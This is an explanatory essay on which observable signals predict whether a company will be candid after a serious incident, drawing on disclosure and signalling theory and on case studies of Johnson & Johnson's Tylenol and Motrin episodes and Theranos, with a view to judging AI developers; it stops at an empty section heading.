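# Which Signals Predict Whether a Company Will Be Candid After a Serious Incident, and What This Means for Judging AI Developers

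## What candor after an incident means and how a signal could predict it

A serious incident is an event in which a company's product, system or conduct causes grave harm, or breaches a boundary meant to prevent it. The company responsible usually knows more than anyone else about what happened, because it holds the logs, test results and internal messages and employs many of the people who can explain them. It also decides, at least for the first days, how much to disclose. When a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, Cruise held the car's video of the dragging, and regulators depended on the company to show it to them.

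Regulators, customers and investors have to decide how far to trust a company before a serious incident has tested it. They set inspection schedules, sign contracts and grant licenses based on signals, which are facts about a company that outsiders can observe beforehand and take as evidence of how it will behave. Medicine, aviation and banking have long faced this problem. It now also arises with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, which run many of the safety tests on their own systems and report the results themselves.

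### Five measures of candor

Candor means telling regulators, victims and the public the material facts promptly, completely and before anyone forces the issue, and correcting what turns out to be wrong. A fact is material if it would change what a sensible listener does next. Five measures make this definition usable across very different cases:

- Time: how long the company took to tell people a material fact after someone with responsibility inside it knew.
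- Completeness: whether the account included the facts that hurt the company.
- Prompting: whether the company spoke before an outsider had found the facts or demanded them. Disclosure that passes this test is unprompted disclosure.
- Correction: whether the company went back and fixed statements that proved wrong, and did so where the original audience would notice.
- Consistency: whether regulators, victims, investors and reporters all heard the same facts.

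Completeness should be judged separately because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of the words and deception by how the audience interprets them. For example, a factory that announces a new valve without mentioning that the old one burst the day before has not lied, but it can still mislead people about whether anything went wrong.

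Consistency across audiences gets less attention than it deserves. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, point out that research on disclosure has mostly studied whether, what and how firms disclose, and has neglected the choice of audience. A company can have good reasons to give a regulator more detail than a newspaper, such as patient privacy or an unpatched security hole. The measure therefore requires a company to give every audience the same facts, but allows the amount of detail to differ.

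Speed and accuracy can conflict, because a company that speaks within a day will make mistakes it could avoid only by waiting until it was certain. A quick account with open corrections should therefore score well. A single grade of "candid" or "evasive" often hides how a company balanced the two.

A company fails at candor when it withholds what it knows. If nobody ran the test, or the report never reached anyone who understood it, the failure is one of monitoring. The remedies differ, since better sensors don't help when a legal department withholds the readings. The distinction is less clear when a company deliberately avoids finding out, for instance by dropping a test that might produce an awkward result. Each case therefore needs three dates, where the evidence allows: when the company could have known about the problem, when it did know, and when it disclosed it.

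### Why silence can pay

In theory, a company should find it hard to stay silent. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe the standard result, which economists call unraveling, in which companies disclose good news, then mediocre news, then bad news, because listeners would otherwise assume something worse. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gave one of the original proofs, for a salesman who may hide facts about his product but may not misstate them.

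Suppose incidents range in severity from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and every company knows its own number. If outsiders assumed that a silent company's number was the average, 5.5, every company with a number from 1 to 5 would gain by disclosing it. The silent companies would then be the 6s to 10s, with an average of 8, so the 6s and 7s would disclose too. That would leave the 8s, 9s and 10s, with an average of 9, so the 8s would disclose, and then the 9s. Only the 10s have nothing to gain from disclosing, so outsiders can infer that any company still silent is a 10.

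Real companies do stay silent, so some assumption in Milgrom's model must fail. The model assumes that a buyer can check both the facts about a product and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom conceded that the second assumption was extreme, and outsiders can rarely check such a statement.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold news. One, which became a standard model, is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any news to withhold. In our example, suppose half of all companies do not know their own severity number, and outsiders cannot tell which half. Informed companies at 7 and above then stay silent, and outsiders estimate the severity of a silent company's incident at about 6.4, which is lower than the true number for each of those informed companies. If only one company in ten does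 not know its number, only companies at 9 and 10 gain by staying silent. An evasive company therefore benefits when other companies honestly do not know how severe their incidents were.

In the model in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes find out whether the firm has received information, and the firm withholds less when they are more likely to find out. This is the theoretical case for caring about an outside record, which is evidence of the incident held by someone the company does not control. For example, a hospital that keeps a copy of its complaint to a device maker can later prove that the device maker knew.

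Milgrom also analyzed a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, up to the limit. The buyer assumes that anything he did not hear is no better than the worst thing he did hear, but he still doesn't learn what was left out. A regulator with two staff and a four-thousand-page file is in roughly the same position.

### Cheap signals and costly ones

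Outsiders tend to judge a company in advance by seven signals. The right-hand column below lists only what the theory predicts for each. "Published commitments" includes the safety framework, a document in which an AI developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Signal | What an outsider can see beforehand | What it would cost an evasive company |
|---|---|---|
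| Reputation | Press praise, rankings, famous directors | Little, if earlier concealment worked |
| Published commitments | Ethics codes, pledges, safety frameworks | Almost nothing until someone enforces them |
| Past openness | Earlier disclosure of smaller problems | Modest, while the problems stay small |
| Compliance record | Violations, fines, clean inspections | Depends on how much inspectors find |
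| Outside scrutiny | Auditors, inspectors or reporters with real access | High, if the company cannot dismiss them or choose what they see |
| Outside records | Logs, samples or complaints in other hands | Often outside the company's choice |
| Treatment of employees who object | What became of people who raised problems, and what their contracts let them say | High, since each of them can contradict the company |

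A signal is cheap if an evasive company can send it about as easily as a candid one. Cheap signals can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer, Rayco, that must give a worker named Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her real ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

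A promise to be open after an accident looks much more like Sally's second situation. Every company wants outsiders to think it is candid, and an evasive company may well want this more. Farrell and Rabin note that when the two sides' interests partly overlap, talk can still convey rough information, which becomes less precise as those interests diverge. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. So a published commitment may deserve slightly more than zero weight even when nobody can enforce it, and a good deal more when a court can.

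Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out what a signal needs to separate good types from bad. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers would net 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, so they don't study. The more productive workers net 1.25 with it and 1 without it, so they do, and the employer can tell the two groups apart by their education. If the requirement is only half a unit, everyone studies and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

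An expensive signal does not necessarily distinguish candid companies from evasive ones. If education cost both workers the same, both would make the same choice. Similarly, a lavish safety report or a large ethics department can cost millions, but an evasive company can pay for it as easily as a candid one. A costly signal is one that requires an evasive company to give up *much more* than a candid one. Lasting access for outsiders to a company's incident records is the obvious candidate. A candid company gives up some staff time and faces some embarrassment, while an evasive company loses the ability to hide when an incident happens. If a company can switch off that access on the day of an incident, it gives up almost nothing by granting it, however generous the access looked when announced.

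Spence used the word "signal" only for attributes an applicant can change and called the unchangeable ones "indices." Outside records are often closer to indices, since hospitals, for example, log injuries regardless of what the manufacturer wants. These records reveal little about a company's character, but they can still help predict candor because a company is likely to gain less by concealing what others have recorded.

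These ideas have already reached AI policy. In October 2023, Georgetown University's CSET research center published a brief on how governments and companies can credibly reveal and assess intentions in AI. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and examines how a signal's meaning shifts over time under perverse incentives. That shift is a serious concern for published commitments, because once customers and regulators reward companies for having a safety framework, companies with no other interest in safety will write one.

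### How far a signal should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on all this. It is how often a signal appears among candid companies divided by how often it appears among evasive ones. Bayes' theorem, which Milgrom used to rank pieces of news from bad to good, gives the rule for using it:

odds of candor after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following figures are invented. Suppose 80% of candid companies publish an ethics code, and so do 70% of evasive ones. The ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, so an observer who thought a company was 50% likely to be candid (odds of one to one) should raise that to about 53% after learning that it publishes a code. Now suppose 60% of candid companies give an independent inspector permanent access to their incident records, but only 15% of evasive ones do. The ratio is 4, so learning that a company gives this access should move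 the same observer from 50% to 80%. More candid companies publish an ethics code than give an inspector access, but the code is nearly useless as evidence because evasive companies publish one almost as often.

With these figures, the absence of a signal also lowers the estimated chance of candor, from 50% to 40% if a company has no ethics code and to 32% if it refuses access. A missing code therefore shifts the estimate more than a published one does. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who starts at 20% reaches only 22% after seeing a code, but 50% if the company grants access.

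Adding up weak signals overstates the evidence unless the signals are independent of one another, which they seldom are. Five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, would raise a 50% belief to 66%. But if one communications team wrote the ethics code, the pledge and the transparency report, an observer who counts them separately is counting the same evidence several times.

### What famous cases leave out

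Such percentages are hard to get for real companies, and famous scandals are a poor source because a concealment becomes well known only if it fails.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, its clients, roughly a fifth of large listed US companies, had to find new auditors while reporters and short sellers went through their accounts. The study compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at these companies and at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies beforehand, which earlier accounting research supports, the difference shows how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses. The study's best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny detects about one fraud in three, with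 a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the US securities regulator took accounting enforcement action. It is also an upper bound, since even the intense scrutiny after Enron must have missed some frauds. These were alleged frauds that mostly ended in settlements, and misleading investors is different from hiding the facts of an accident, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to how often companies conceal facts after an incident.

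This kind of selection can make a sign of candor look like a sign of dishonesty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies under close outside scrutiny and 100 under very little all suffer an incident. Twenty of the closely watched companies hide something, and 15 of those get caught. Forty of the others hide something, and 10 of those get caught. Anyone counting scandals would find 15 among the closely watched companies and 10 among the others, and would conclude that scrutiny goes with dishonesty, even though the closely watched companies hid things half as often.

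Reputations suffer from the same defect. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller whose public score registers every honest admission of a fault but only those lies that someone detects. If the seller lies about a share *u* of its faulty goods, and others detect a share *γ* of the lies, the score settles at

(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + *γu*)

In the model, a seller that lies half the time and gets caught in a third of its lies ends up with a score of 0.75, which makes it look 75% honest when it is only 50% honest. An undetected lie looks the same as a period in which there was nothing to admit. Periods with good products don't change the score, since they give no evidence of how the seller behaves when the product is bad. In much the same way, the clean record of a company that has never had a known incident may be decent evidence about its engineering but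 is very thin evidence about its candor.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also consider buyers who know the detection rate and correct for it. The seller gains nothing from managing its score when buyers do this, whereas it gains 41% more sales under the model's default settings when they take the score at face value. The result comes from a mathematical model of a marketplace and uses no company data, but any outsider can try the same correction by asking how likely it is that past lies would have come out before giving a company credit for a spotless record.

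Hindsight can also make a signal look more predictive than it is. Once people know the outcome, they tend to think it was foreseeable, and they look back for warnings that fit. A founder's secrecy looks damning if the company later deceived its regulator, but plenty of companies with secretive founders never deceived anyone, and they get less attention. Calculating a likelihood ratio helps because it requires also counting how often the same warning appeared at companies that later told the truth. A fair test also uses only what an outsider could have seen at the time.

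Past openness is also a weak signal because the earlier disclosures usually concerned smaller things. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows how someone becomes credible by being repeatedly reliable, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), writing about intelligence sources, note that in such models early trust-building typically comes before exploitation. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a party with hidden bad motives that may behave well while the stakes are small because larger stakes lie ahead. The biased party in that model receives advice, whereas a company gives out information, so the result applies to companies only by analogy.

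Arcaklioglu and Eksin partly disagree. In their model, a seller gains nothing by building trust and then exploiting it, so long as the seller's score adjusts slowly and demand stays steady. But when they simulated seasonal demand, which made sales more valuable at some times than at others, these cycles became profitable. A ruinous incident resembles an extreme peak in demand, because concealment may be worth more then than in all the quiet years before it. The incident may also leave the company with little future to protect. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honest signaling, and a company that might not survive the truth has a similar reason not to care about its reputation. A long record of small admissions is therefore good evidence about whether a company will make the next small admission. In predicting candor after a ruinous incident,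 the earlier disclosures that deserve real weight are those that hurt the company.

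## Johnson and Johnson: the Tylenol poisonings of 1982 and the Motrin recall of 2009

Johnson & Johnson's withdrawal of Tylenol capsules in October 1982 is probably the best-known example of a company putting the public first at great expense to itself. Twenty-six years later, McNeil, the subsidiary that made Tylenol, found that some tablets of Motrin, another of its painkillers, did not dissolve properly. It hired people to pose as ordinary customers and buy the tablets back from shops. If costly past conduct predicts later candor, the Tylenol withdrawal should have been an excellent sign that the company would be open about the Motrin defect.

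### Seven deaths in Chicago

Between September 29 and October 1, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The killings remain unsolved. Tylenol held about 35% of the US market for painkillers and, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), brought in 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits.

The company learned of the deaths from a newspaper reporter. Edmund Donoghue, the county's deputy chief medical examiner, called McNeil before warning the public. According to a Chicago Tribune investigation republished by Windy City Word, McNeil's executives asked whether he had to name Tylenol and whether the warning was a little premature. He asked if they had a better alternative. They did not, and he gave the first public warning on television that morning. The company therefore never had a chance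 to disclose the deaths unprompted.

The company did have one awkward fact that outsiders lacked, which was that a laboratory beside McNeil's Pennsylvania factory used cyanide to test raw materials. David Collins, McNeil's chairman, flew to the plant that day and asked whether anyone there used cyanide. Managers told him no, but he learned about the laboratory later in the day. The company had to reverse itself, and it told the press the next morning. It did well on the measures of time and correction. On October 5, a toxicologist from the medical examiner's office toured the plant and found the cyanide in three unlocked laboratories. By the company's own count, more than 1,000 people could enter them. Tests by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that McNeil's cyanide did not match the poison in the capsules.

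The company also gave investigators lists of disgruntled employees and customers. Its own staff tested more than ten million of the returned capsules while the police were still considering whether a Johnson & Johnson employee was the killer. The head of the state police approved this arrangement, and the company's testing found more poisoned capsules. But the arrangement left outsiders relying on the company's honesty for part of the evidence.

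### Who wanted the recall

Johnson & Johnson quickly recalled two production lots totaling about 264,000 bottles. On October 5 it recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country, about 31 million bottles, at a cost of about $100 million.

The popular account, in which the company was bolder than the government, comes largely from James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman. Burke told Moore that he had favored recalling all Extra-Strength capsules, while the FBI and the FDA advised against acting hastily. He said the FBI did not want the killer to feel he was winning, and the FDA feared that a recall would cause more anxiety than it relieved. By his account, the FDA agreed only after an apparent copycat poisoning in California.

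The Tribune investigation gives a different account, in which the FDA pushed for a nationwide recall of Extra-Strength capsules while also trying to reassure the public about over-the-counter painkillers. Tyrone Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, remembered asking Burke to pull all his product from the shelves, and Burke took a few days to agree. Chicago's mayor, Jane Byrne, banned all Tylenol products on October 2 over the company's objections. The company said it could support removing Extra-Strength capsules but not a ban that also covered a prescription painkiller hospitals relied on.

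Both accounts of the FDA could be partly right, since different officials may have wanted different things on different days. But at least two public officials wanted the company to do more, and sooner, than it did. Fahner still said its executives "couldn't have been better."

McNeil later sued its insurers to recover the cost of the recall and lost. In *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co.*, the federal judge, Barry (1986), recorded McNeil's position that its main reason for the recall was moral, and also found strong business reasons. McNeil would have lost much of its market if it had not acted promptly, and it conceded that leaving the capsules on sale would have been negligent or grossly negligent if anyone else had died. The judge thought criminal charges might also have followed.

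When Burke's team chose the recall, the company faced a real expense, since its own insurance department had been telling the board each year that it had no recall coverage. But an evasive company would probably have recalled the capsules too, because by October 5 the whole country knew about the poison, and keeping them on sale could have ruined any manufacturer. McNeil argued that other companies would have done the same out of moral duty, and the judge accepted that most would. If so, the likelihood ratio for the recall is close to 1, and the most famous part of the story is weak evidence of candor. The prompt correction about the cyanide is stronger evidence, because an evasive company would have been tempted to delay it.

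### The secret buy-back

In November 2008 McNeil found that a batch of Motrin from its Puerto Rico plant dissolved too slowly, so buyers might get less ibuprofen than they expected. It told the FDA six days later but did not tell shops or customers. In December it found the same defect in a second batch. The fullest chronology is in an Oregon appeal ruling by Chief Judge Haselton (2015), *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Johnson & Johnson*. The court took the state's allegations as true to decide whether the case could proceed. The state alleged that McNeil told the FDA that the second batch had gone into 8-tablet vials, but not that it had also gone into 24-tablet bottles.

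The company had shipped 88,104 of the vials. In the spring of 2009 a contractor sent buyers to about 250 shops to see how many were left, with orders to buy whatever they found and tell the staff nothing about the product. In June a second contractor began a sweep of about 5,000 shops. Its draft instructions told buyers to act like regular customers and, in capital letters, never to mention a recall.

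Some of the reasons are in emails that congressional investigators later obtained. The emails appear in the transcript of a September 2010 hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011). One McNeil executive called the arrangement "a major win for us, as it limits the press." When the estimated cost doubled to about $400,000, McNeil's president, Peter Luther, complained about the expense and told colleagues to get it done as soon as possible. In another email, the "candid response" suggested for customers who couldn't find the vials was that McNeil no longer made them. This was true, but it would not have told customers with defective tablets at home about the defect.

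The plan failed in July 2009, when one of the hired buyers in Oregon grew uneasy about the secrecy and told the state's Board of Pharmacy, which told the FDA. By July 16 the FDA had told the company in writing that it expected a public recall. The FDA dates the recall of the vials to early August. The company did not publicly notify shops and wholesalers about the 24-tablet bottles until February 2010, about 14 months after it found the second defective batch.

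By then, little was left to recall. The buyers found 41 of the 828 suspect vials that had gone on sale in Oregon. Customers had presumably bought the other 787, or 95%.

### The company's defense

William Weldon, then Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, told the committee that the tablets were safe and merely slow to work, and that McNeil had tried to be open with the FDA. The FDA agreed that the tablets were safe, but McNeil had acknowledged that the weaker dose might lead to worse pain, fever or inflammation.

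It is less clear how much the FDA knew. One McNeil email described an agreement with the agency to conduct a "soft market withdrawal" instead of a formal recall, and another said the FDA was "really bending the rules." But the company could not supply proof of an agreement when the committee asked for it, FDAnews reported in *J&J, House Committee Disagree on FDA OK of 'Phantom Recall'* (2010).

At the hearing, Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, said that in March 2009 McNeil told the FDA it expected none of the tablets to be left in shops, while its own staff expected to find some. In April it reported that about 1% of the batches remained, although an internal email days earlier had projected 6.3%. (The email also qualified that figure, but a questioner interrupted Sharfstein before he could explain how.) McNeil told the FDA in the April report that it was removing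 tablets from shops, but did not mention that the buyers were hiding their purpose.

Sharfstein also blamed his own agency, conceding in his written testimony, *Statement of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D.* (2010), that the FDA should have told McNeil to conduct a recall before July. The agency could not legally order one, and he said the system depended on "full and open disclosure, trust," and companies accepting their responsibilities. Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, argued that FDA staff in Puerto Rico had been complicit. The committee could not question the official at the center of that charge because the Justice Department regarded her as a central witness in a criminal investigation.

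Weldon said McNeil had also written to its trade customers in May 2009. That is hard to reconcile with McNeil ordering buyers a month later to deceive shop staff, and Oregon alleged that no retailer there received any warning. Even if Weldon was right, McNeil did not tell people who had already taken the tablets, or still had them at home, about the problem. Weldon eventually agreed that buyers had visited more than 200 shops before McNeil told the FDA about the purchases, and he called this a mistake.

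Oregon sued in January 2011. The company argued that the state could not show that any defective Motrin had reached Oregon. The state replied that the company had caused this uncertainty by secretly buying up tablets and warning nobody in time. A trial judge dismissed the case, but Haselton and two colleagues revived it, ruling that a seller can be liable for hiding a known risk of a defect. In May 2017 Johnson & Johnson settled for $406,100 plus interest, fees and costs, according to Mealey's (2017). The $406,100 was roughly what McNeil had expected to spend on the buy-back. The settlement did not establish what happened, so the best evidence remains the company's own emails and its executives' admissions under oath.

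### What had changed by 2009

Johnson & Johnson had the same name, reputation and Credo in both episodes. The Credo is a published statement of values that puts the users of the company's products ahead of profit. Executives talked about it in interviews after the poisonings, and in 2010 Weldon cited it to Congress while admitting that the company had let those users down. The Credo may have guided Burke in 1982, but an outsider who read it in 2008 would have learned almost nothing about what McNeil was about to do.

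Much else was different:

| | Tylenol, 1982 | Motrin, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the response | The parent company's chairman | Executives at the subsidiary |
| Source of the problem | An unknown poisoner | The company's own factory |
| Harm | Seven deaths within days | Painkillers that worked slowly or weakly |
| How outsiders learned of it | A medical examiner announced it within hours | The FDA heard of the defect in days; customers heard nothing for months |
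| Main risk of staying silent | More deaths, and possibly criminal charges | Someone might notice the buyers |

Johnson & Johnson may have found it easy to be candid about the Tylenol poisonings because an outsider was to blame. Disclosure can win sympathy for a company that is a victim, but it gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence against a company that is at fault. In surveys taken soon after the poisonings, 87% of Tylenol users said they knew the maker was not responsible, although 61% still did not expect to buy the capsules again. Burke's team could reasonably hope that openness would help win those customers back.

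The timing mostly supports this reading. By the first evening, McNeil's executives were convinced the poisoning had not happened at their plant. Early the next morning they learned that a victim's capsules had come from a different factory, in Texas, which made tampering in Chicago by far the most likely explanation. The company told the press about its cyanide only after that. But Collins said the Texas news meant nothing to him at first, and the police had not yet ruled out an employee. So the disclosure carried some risk, but less than if the evidence had pointed to the factory.

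The company could be blamed for one thing in 1982, its failure to adopt tamper-evident packaging earlier. Collins later told the Tribune that the company had been considering such packaging for years before the murders. In court it denied any responsibility for the deaths, and in 1986 it was still fighting the victims' lawsuits. A company can contest liability without hiding facts, but this did not fit Johnson and Johnson's reputation for generosity.

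Blame cannot be the whole explanation, because the odds of getting caught had also changed. The company could not have hidden seven poisonings, but a customer whose headache lingered after taking Motrin had no reason to suspect the tablet. A later, much larger recall helps separate the two factors, because McNeil was again clearly at fault but went public while under close outside scrutiny. In February 2010, the FDA summoned Johnson & Johnson's senior executives to an extraordinary meeting about McNeil's conduct, including the secret buy-back. In April, during an FDA inspection of its Pennsylvania plant, McNeil stopped making liquid medicines and publicly recalled more than 135 million bottles of children's products. The FDA never established a link between those products and any serious illness.

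Who made the decision probably mattered too. In 1982 Burke took charge, and he told Moore that he had trouble convincing "the McNeil people that we didn't care what it cost." In 2009 the McNeil people were in charge, and they were worried about $400,000. Colleen Goggins, who ran Johnson & Johnson's consumer businesses, testified that she had known nothing about the buyers' instructions, though one congressman told her he did not believe it. If she was right, McNeil made the decision, although the reputation was its parent company's. Anyone who relied on the Tylenol story in 2008 was relying on the conduct of a chairman who had since left, and who had had to overcome resistance from the subsidiary that would handle the Motrin. One company's history cannot show how often reputations mislead, which would take studies of many recalls.

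## Theranos: a famous board and a secret technology

Theranos, a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, California, owed its reputation mainly to the people who invested in it, joined its board or wrote about it, whereas Johnson & Johnson had at least earned its reputation by withdrawing a product at great expense. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, after dropping out of Stanford. She promised to run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and in late 2013 the company began selling tests to the public, mostly in Walgreens pharmacies.

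The company developed about 300 tests for small samples, but only twelve ever ran on the Edison, the one machine of its own that it used on patients, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). That federal appeals ruling upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Theranos ran its other tests on other manufacturers' machines, and several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe otherwise.

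### What an outsider could see before October 2015

Theranos's favorable signs were easy to find. Investors valued the company at $9 billion, according to *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), the Wall Street Journal investigation that began its collapse. Its directors had included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and a retired general, James Mattis. Walgreens had given it space in dozens of stores, and admirers compared Holmes to Steve Jobs.

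These endorsements were not independent of one another. Holmes put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on reports that praised her device, and told Walgreens by email that the reports were independent validations by those companies. The companies' representatives testified that they had neither validated the technology nor authorized the use of the logos. Investors saw the same reports, and Holmes and Balwani also told them that the Walgreens partnership was expanding when Walgreens was cutting it back. The false endorsement from Pfizer may therefore have helped Theranos win the endorsement of Walgreens, which then helped bring in investors.

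The board was impressive but had little power over Holmes and little relevant expertise. Parloff (2016) pointed out in *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* that Holmes owned more than half the stock, and that she and Balwani were the board's entire executive committee. The other directors could not remove her. Most of the famous directors came from politics and the military, so they were poorly placed to judge a blood test. Mattis did know enough to judge one of the company's claims. Investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe the military was using the device in the field, and Mattis testified that it never had. An investor could have learned this by asking him, but his name on the board probably made the question seem unnecessary.

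Admiring press coverage was little better, because reporters got much of their information from the company. Parloff wrote a favorable article for Fortune in 2014 and later said Theranos had misled him. In a letter published under the names of Buchanan and Task (2015), the company replied that he had made faulty assumptions.

The unfavorable signs were less conspicuous. Theranos had published no peer-reviewed evidence that its device worked. The largest venture-capital firms specializing in health care, which were among the investors best able to judge Theranos, did not appear on lists of its backers. Customers could also see that staff often drew blood from the arm with a needle, even though the company was built on avoiding this. Walgreens scaled back its plans partly because the share of these draws was so high.

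### Checks that the company could steer

Theranos faced outside checks, and some made it look better than it was. US laboratories must pass proficiency tests, in which an accredited organization sends them samples several times a year and compares their results with those of similar laboratories. Theranos's general counsel said the company had never failed one.

In early 2014, however, its staff ran some of these samples on both the Edison and other companies' machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer, and an employee asked which set to report. Balwani replied, copying in Holmes, that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with." Former employees told Carreyrou that he then ordered them to report only the results from the other machines, although they routinely used the Edison for those four tests on patients. A passing grade was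 therefore evidence of how accurate the other companies' machines were. The company said that preservatives in the samples could interfere with its technology and that regulators knew about its procedures.

In July 2015 the FDA cleared Theranos's herpes test. This was real outside verification, but it covered only one of the more than 240 tests the company offered. Fortune (2015) wrote that the FDA appeared to accept the basic validity of Holmes's platform, "at least as to that test," a qualification readers could easily miss.

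The company's demonstrations misled the people who watched them. Important guests gave blood and watched a Theranos device that seemed to be analyzing it. The device was actually running a "null protocol", which did no analysis, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on another manufacturer's machine. Theranos later complained that the Journal had turned down a demonstration, but it had already faked such demonstrations for investors.

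Theranos was much less willing to allow checks it could not control. It cited "trade secrets" when Carreyrou asked how many tests ran on its own device and how it prepared samples. An honest company may well want to keep its chemistry secret, but outsiders can check a blood test's accuracy without knowing how it works. They can send blood from the same person to two laboratories and compare the results. In March 2016, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published a comparison showing that Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as two large competitors.

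Others had asked for evidence much earlier. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos gave evasive answers to technical questions, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Carmen Washington, a nurse at a Walgreens clinic in Phoenix, asked for data comparing results from finger-prick blood with results from blood drawn from a vein. She told Carreyrou the company never produced any, while Theranos said it had. Both experiences were accurate warning signs, but the public did not know about either.

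### Disclosure under pressure

Holmes declined the Journal's interview requests for more than five months. During that time, Theranos deleted the sentence "Many of our tests require only a few drops of blood" from its website. The company's general counsel said the change was for "marketing accuracy." The deletion corrected the website but didn't alert anyone who had already believed the claim.

The Journal published its first article questioning Theranos's technology in mid-October 2015. In its first reply, the company blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees" and said it led the industry in transparency (reprinted in Business Insider, *Theranos calls explosive WSJ story questioning its technology 'baseless' and 'erroneous'*). A week after the article, Theranos published a longer rebuttal (described in Luckerson, 2015, *Theranos fires back at Wall Street Journal stories*).

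In between, while answering questions on stage, Holmes said, "We have never used commercially available equipment for finger-stick tests," as reported in Engadget's *Theranos CEO strikes back over blood test scrutiny (update from WSJ)* (2015). The Ninth Circuit later described how finger-prick samples went to either the Edison or a *modified* machine from another manufacturer. Her statement may have been literally true, if a modified machine is not "commercially available," but it still gave the audience a false impression of whose technology was testing their blood.

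She also publicly described the pause in most finger-prick tests as voluntary, saying that Theranos had chosen to seek FDA approval for them, and she said the FDA had cleared the company's collection tube. According to Parloff, Theranos stopped the tests after an FDA inspector judged the tube an "uncleared medical device."

The next disclosures came from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. CMS inspected the company's California laboratory without warning in late 2015, and told the company in January 2016 that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy." *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) recounts what the Journal learned in March from the unpublished inspection report. Over six months, the company had given 81 patients results from a blood-clotting test despite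 erratic quality checks. Doctors use that test to set doses of blood thinners. Kingshuk Das, the newly hired laboratory director, said in a statement that the company had "no reason to believe" the problems had affected patients' health.

CMS released a redacted version of the report on March 31, minutes before the Journal published an analysis of a full copy. In October 2014, 29% of quality checks on the company's own devices had fallen outside the range Theranos considered acceptable, and it had kept using the machines. The company now admitted "mistakes in the past" at the laboratory.

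Das was giving Holmes a much worse account in private. He testified that he told her the Edisons "apparently were not performing from the very beginning," and that she blamed the laboratory's procedures rather than the device. Investors testified that she "downplayed" the inspection to them in 2016. Theranos therefore did badly on consistency as well as speed.

The public learned from the press in April that CMS had threatened to revoke the laboratory's license and bar Holmes and Balwani from the blood-testing industry for two years. In May the Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported that Theranos had told CMS it was voiding every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. The company had also sent doctors and patients tens of thousands of corrected reports, some for tests on conventional machines. A spokeswoman confirmed the voiding to Fortune (Huddleston, 2016, *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years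 of Blood-Test Results*).

The company told at least some of the people affected before the press found out, since some Phoenix doctors had received corrected reports in the preceding weeks. According to KQED's *Theranos Corrects Tens of Thousands of Blood Tests*, one report concerned a patient who had gone to an emergency room needlessly because of the original result. But the company sent these corrections while CMS was deciding whether to close its laboratory, and more than two years after Balwani and Holmes received the email about conflicting results. The trial judge later treated the voiding as involuntary, and the appeals court let that stand, though it accepted that the evidence could support either view.

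Even the corrections were incomplete. In February 2017, *We Just Learned a Lot More About How Badly Theranos Labs Screwed Up* (Mukherjee, 2017) described another federal inspection report, which the Journal had obtained through a public records request. Inspectors of the company's Arizona laboratory found that Theranos had not made sure it notified every patient who might have received an inaccurate result. Theranos argued that the errors would not have changed any medical decisions.

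### The employees who objected

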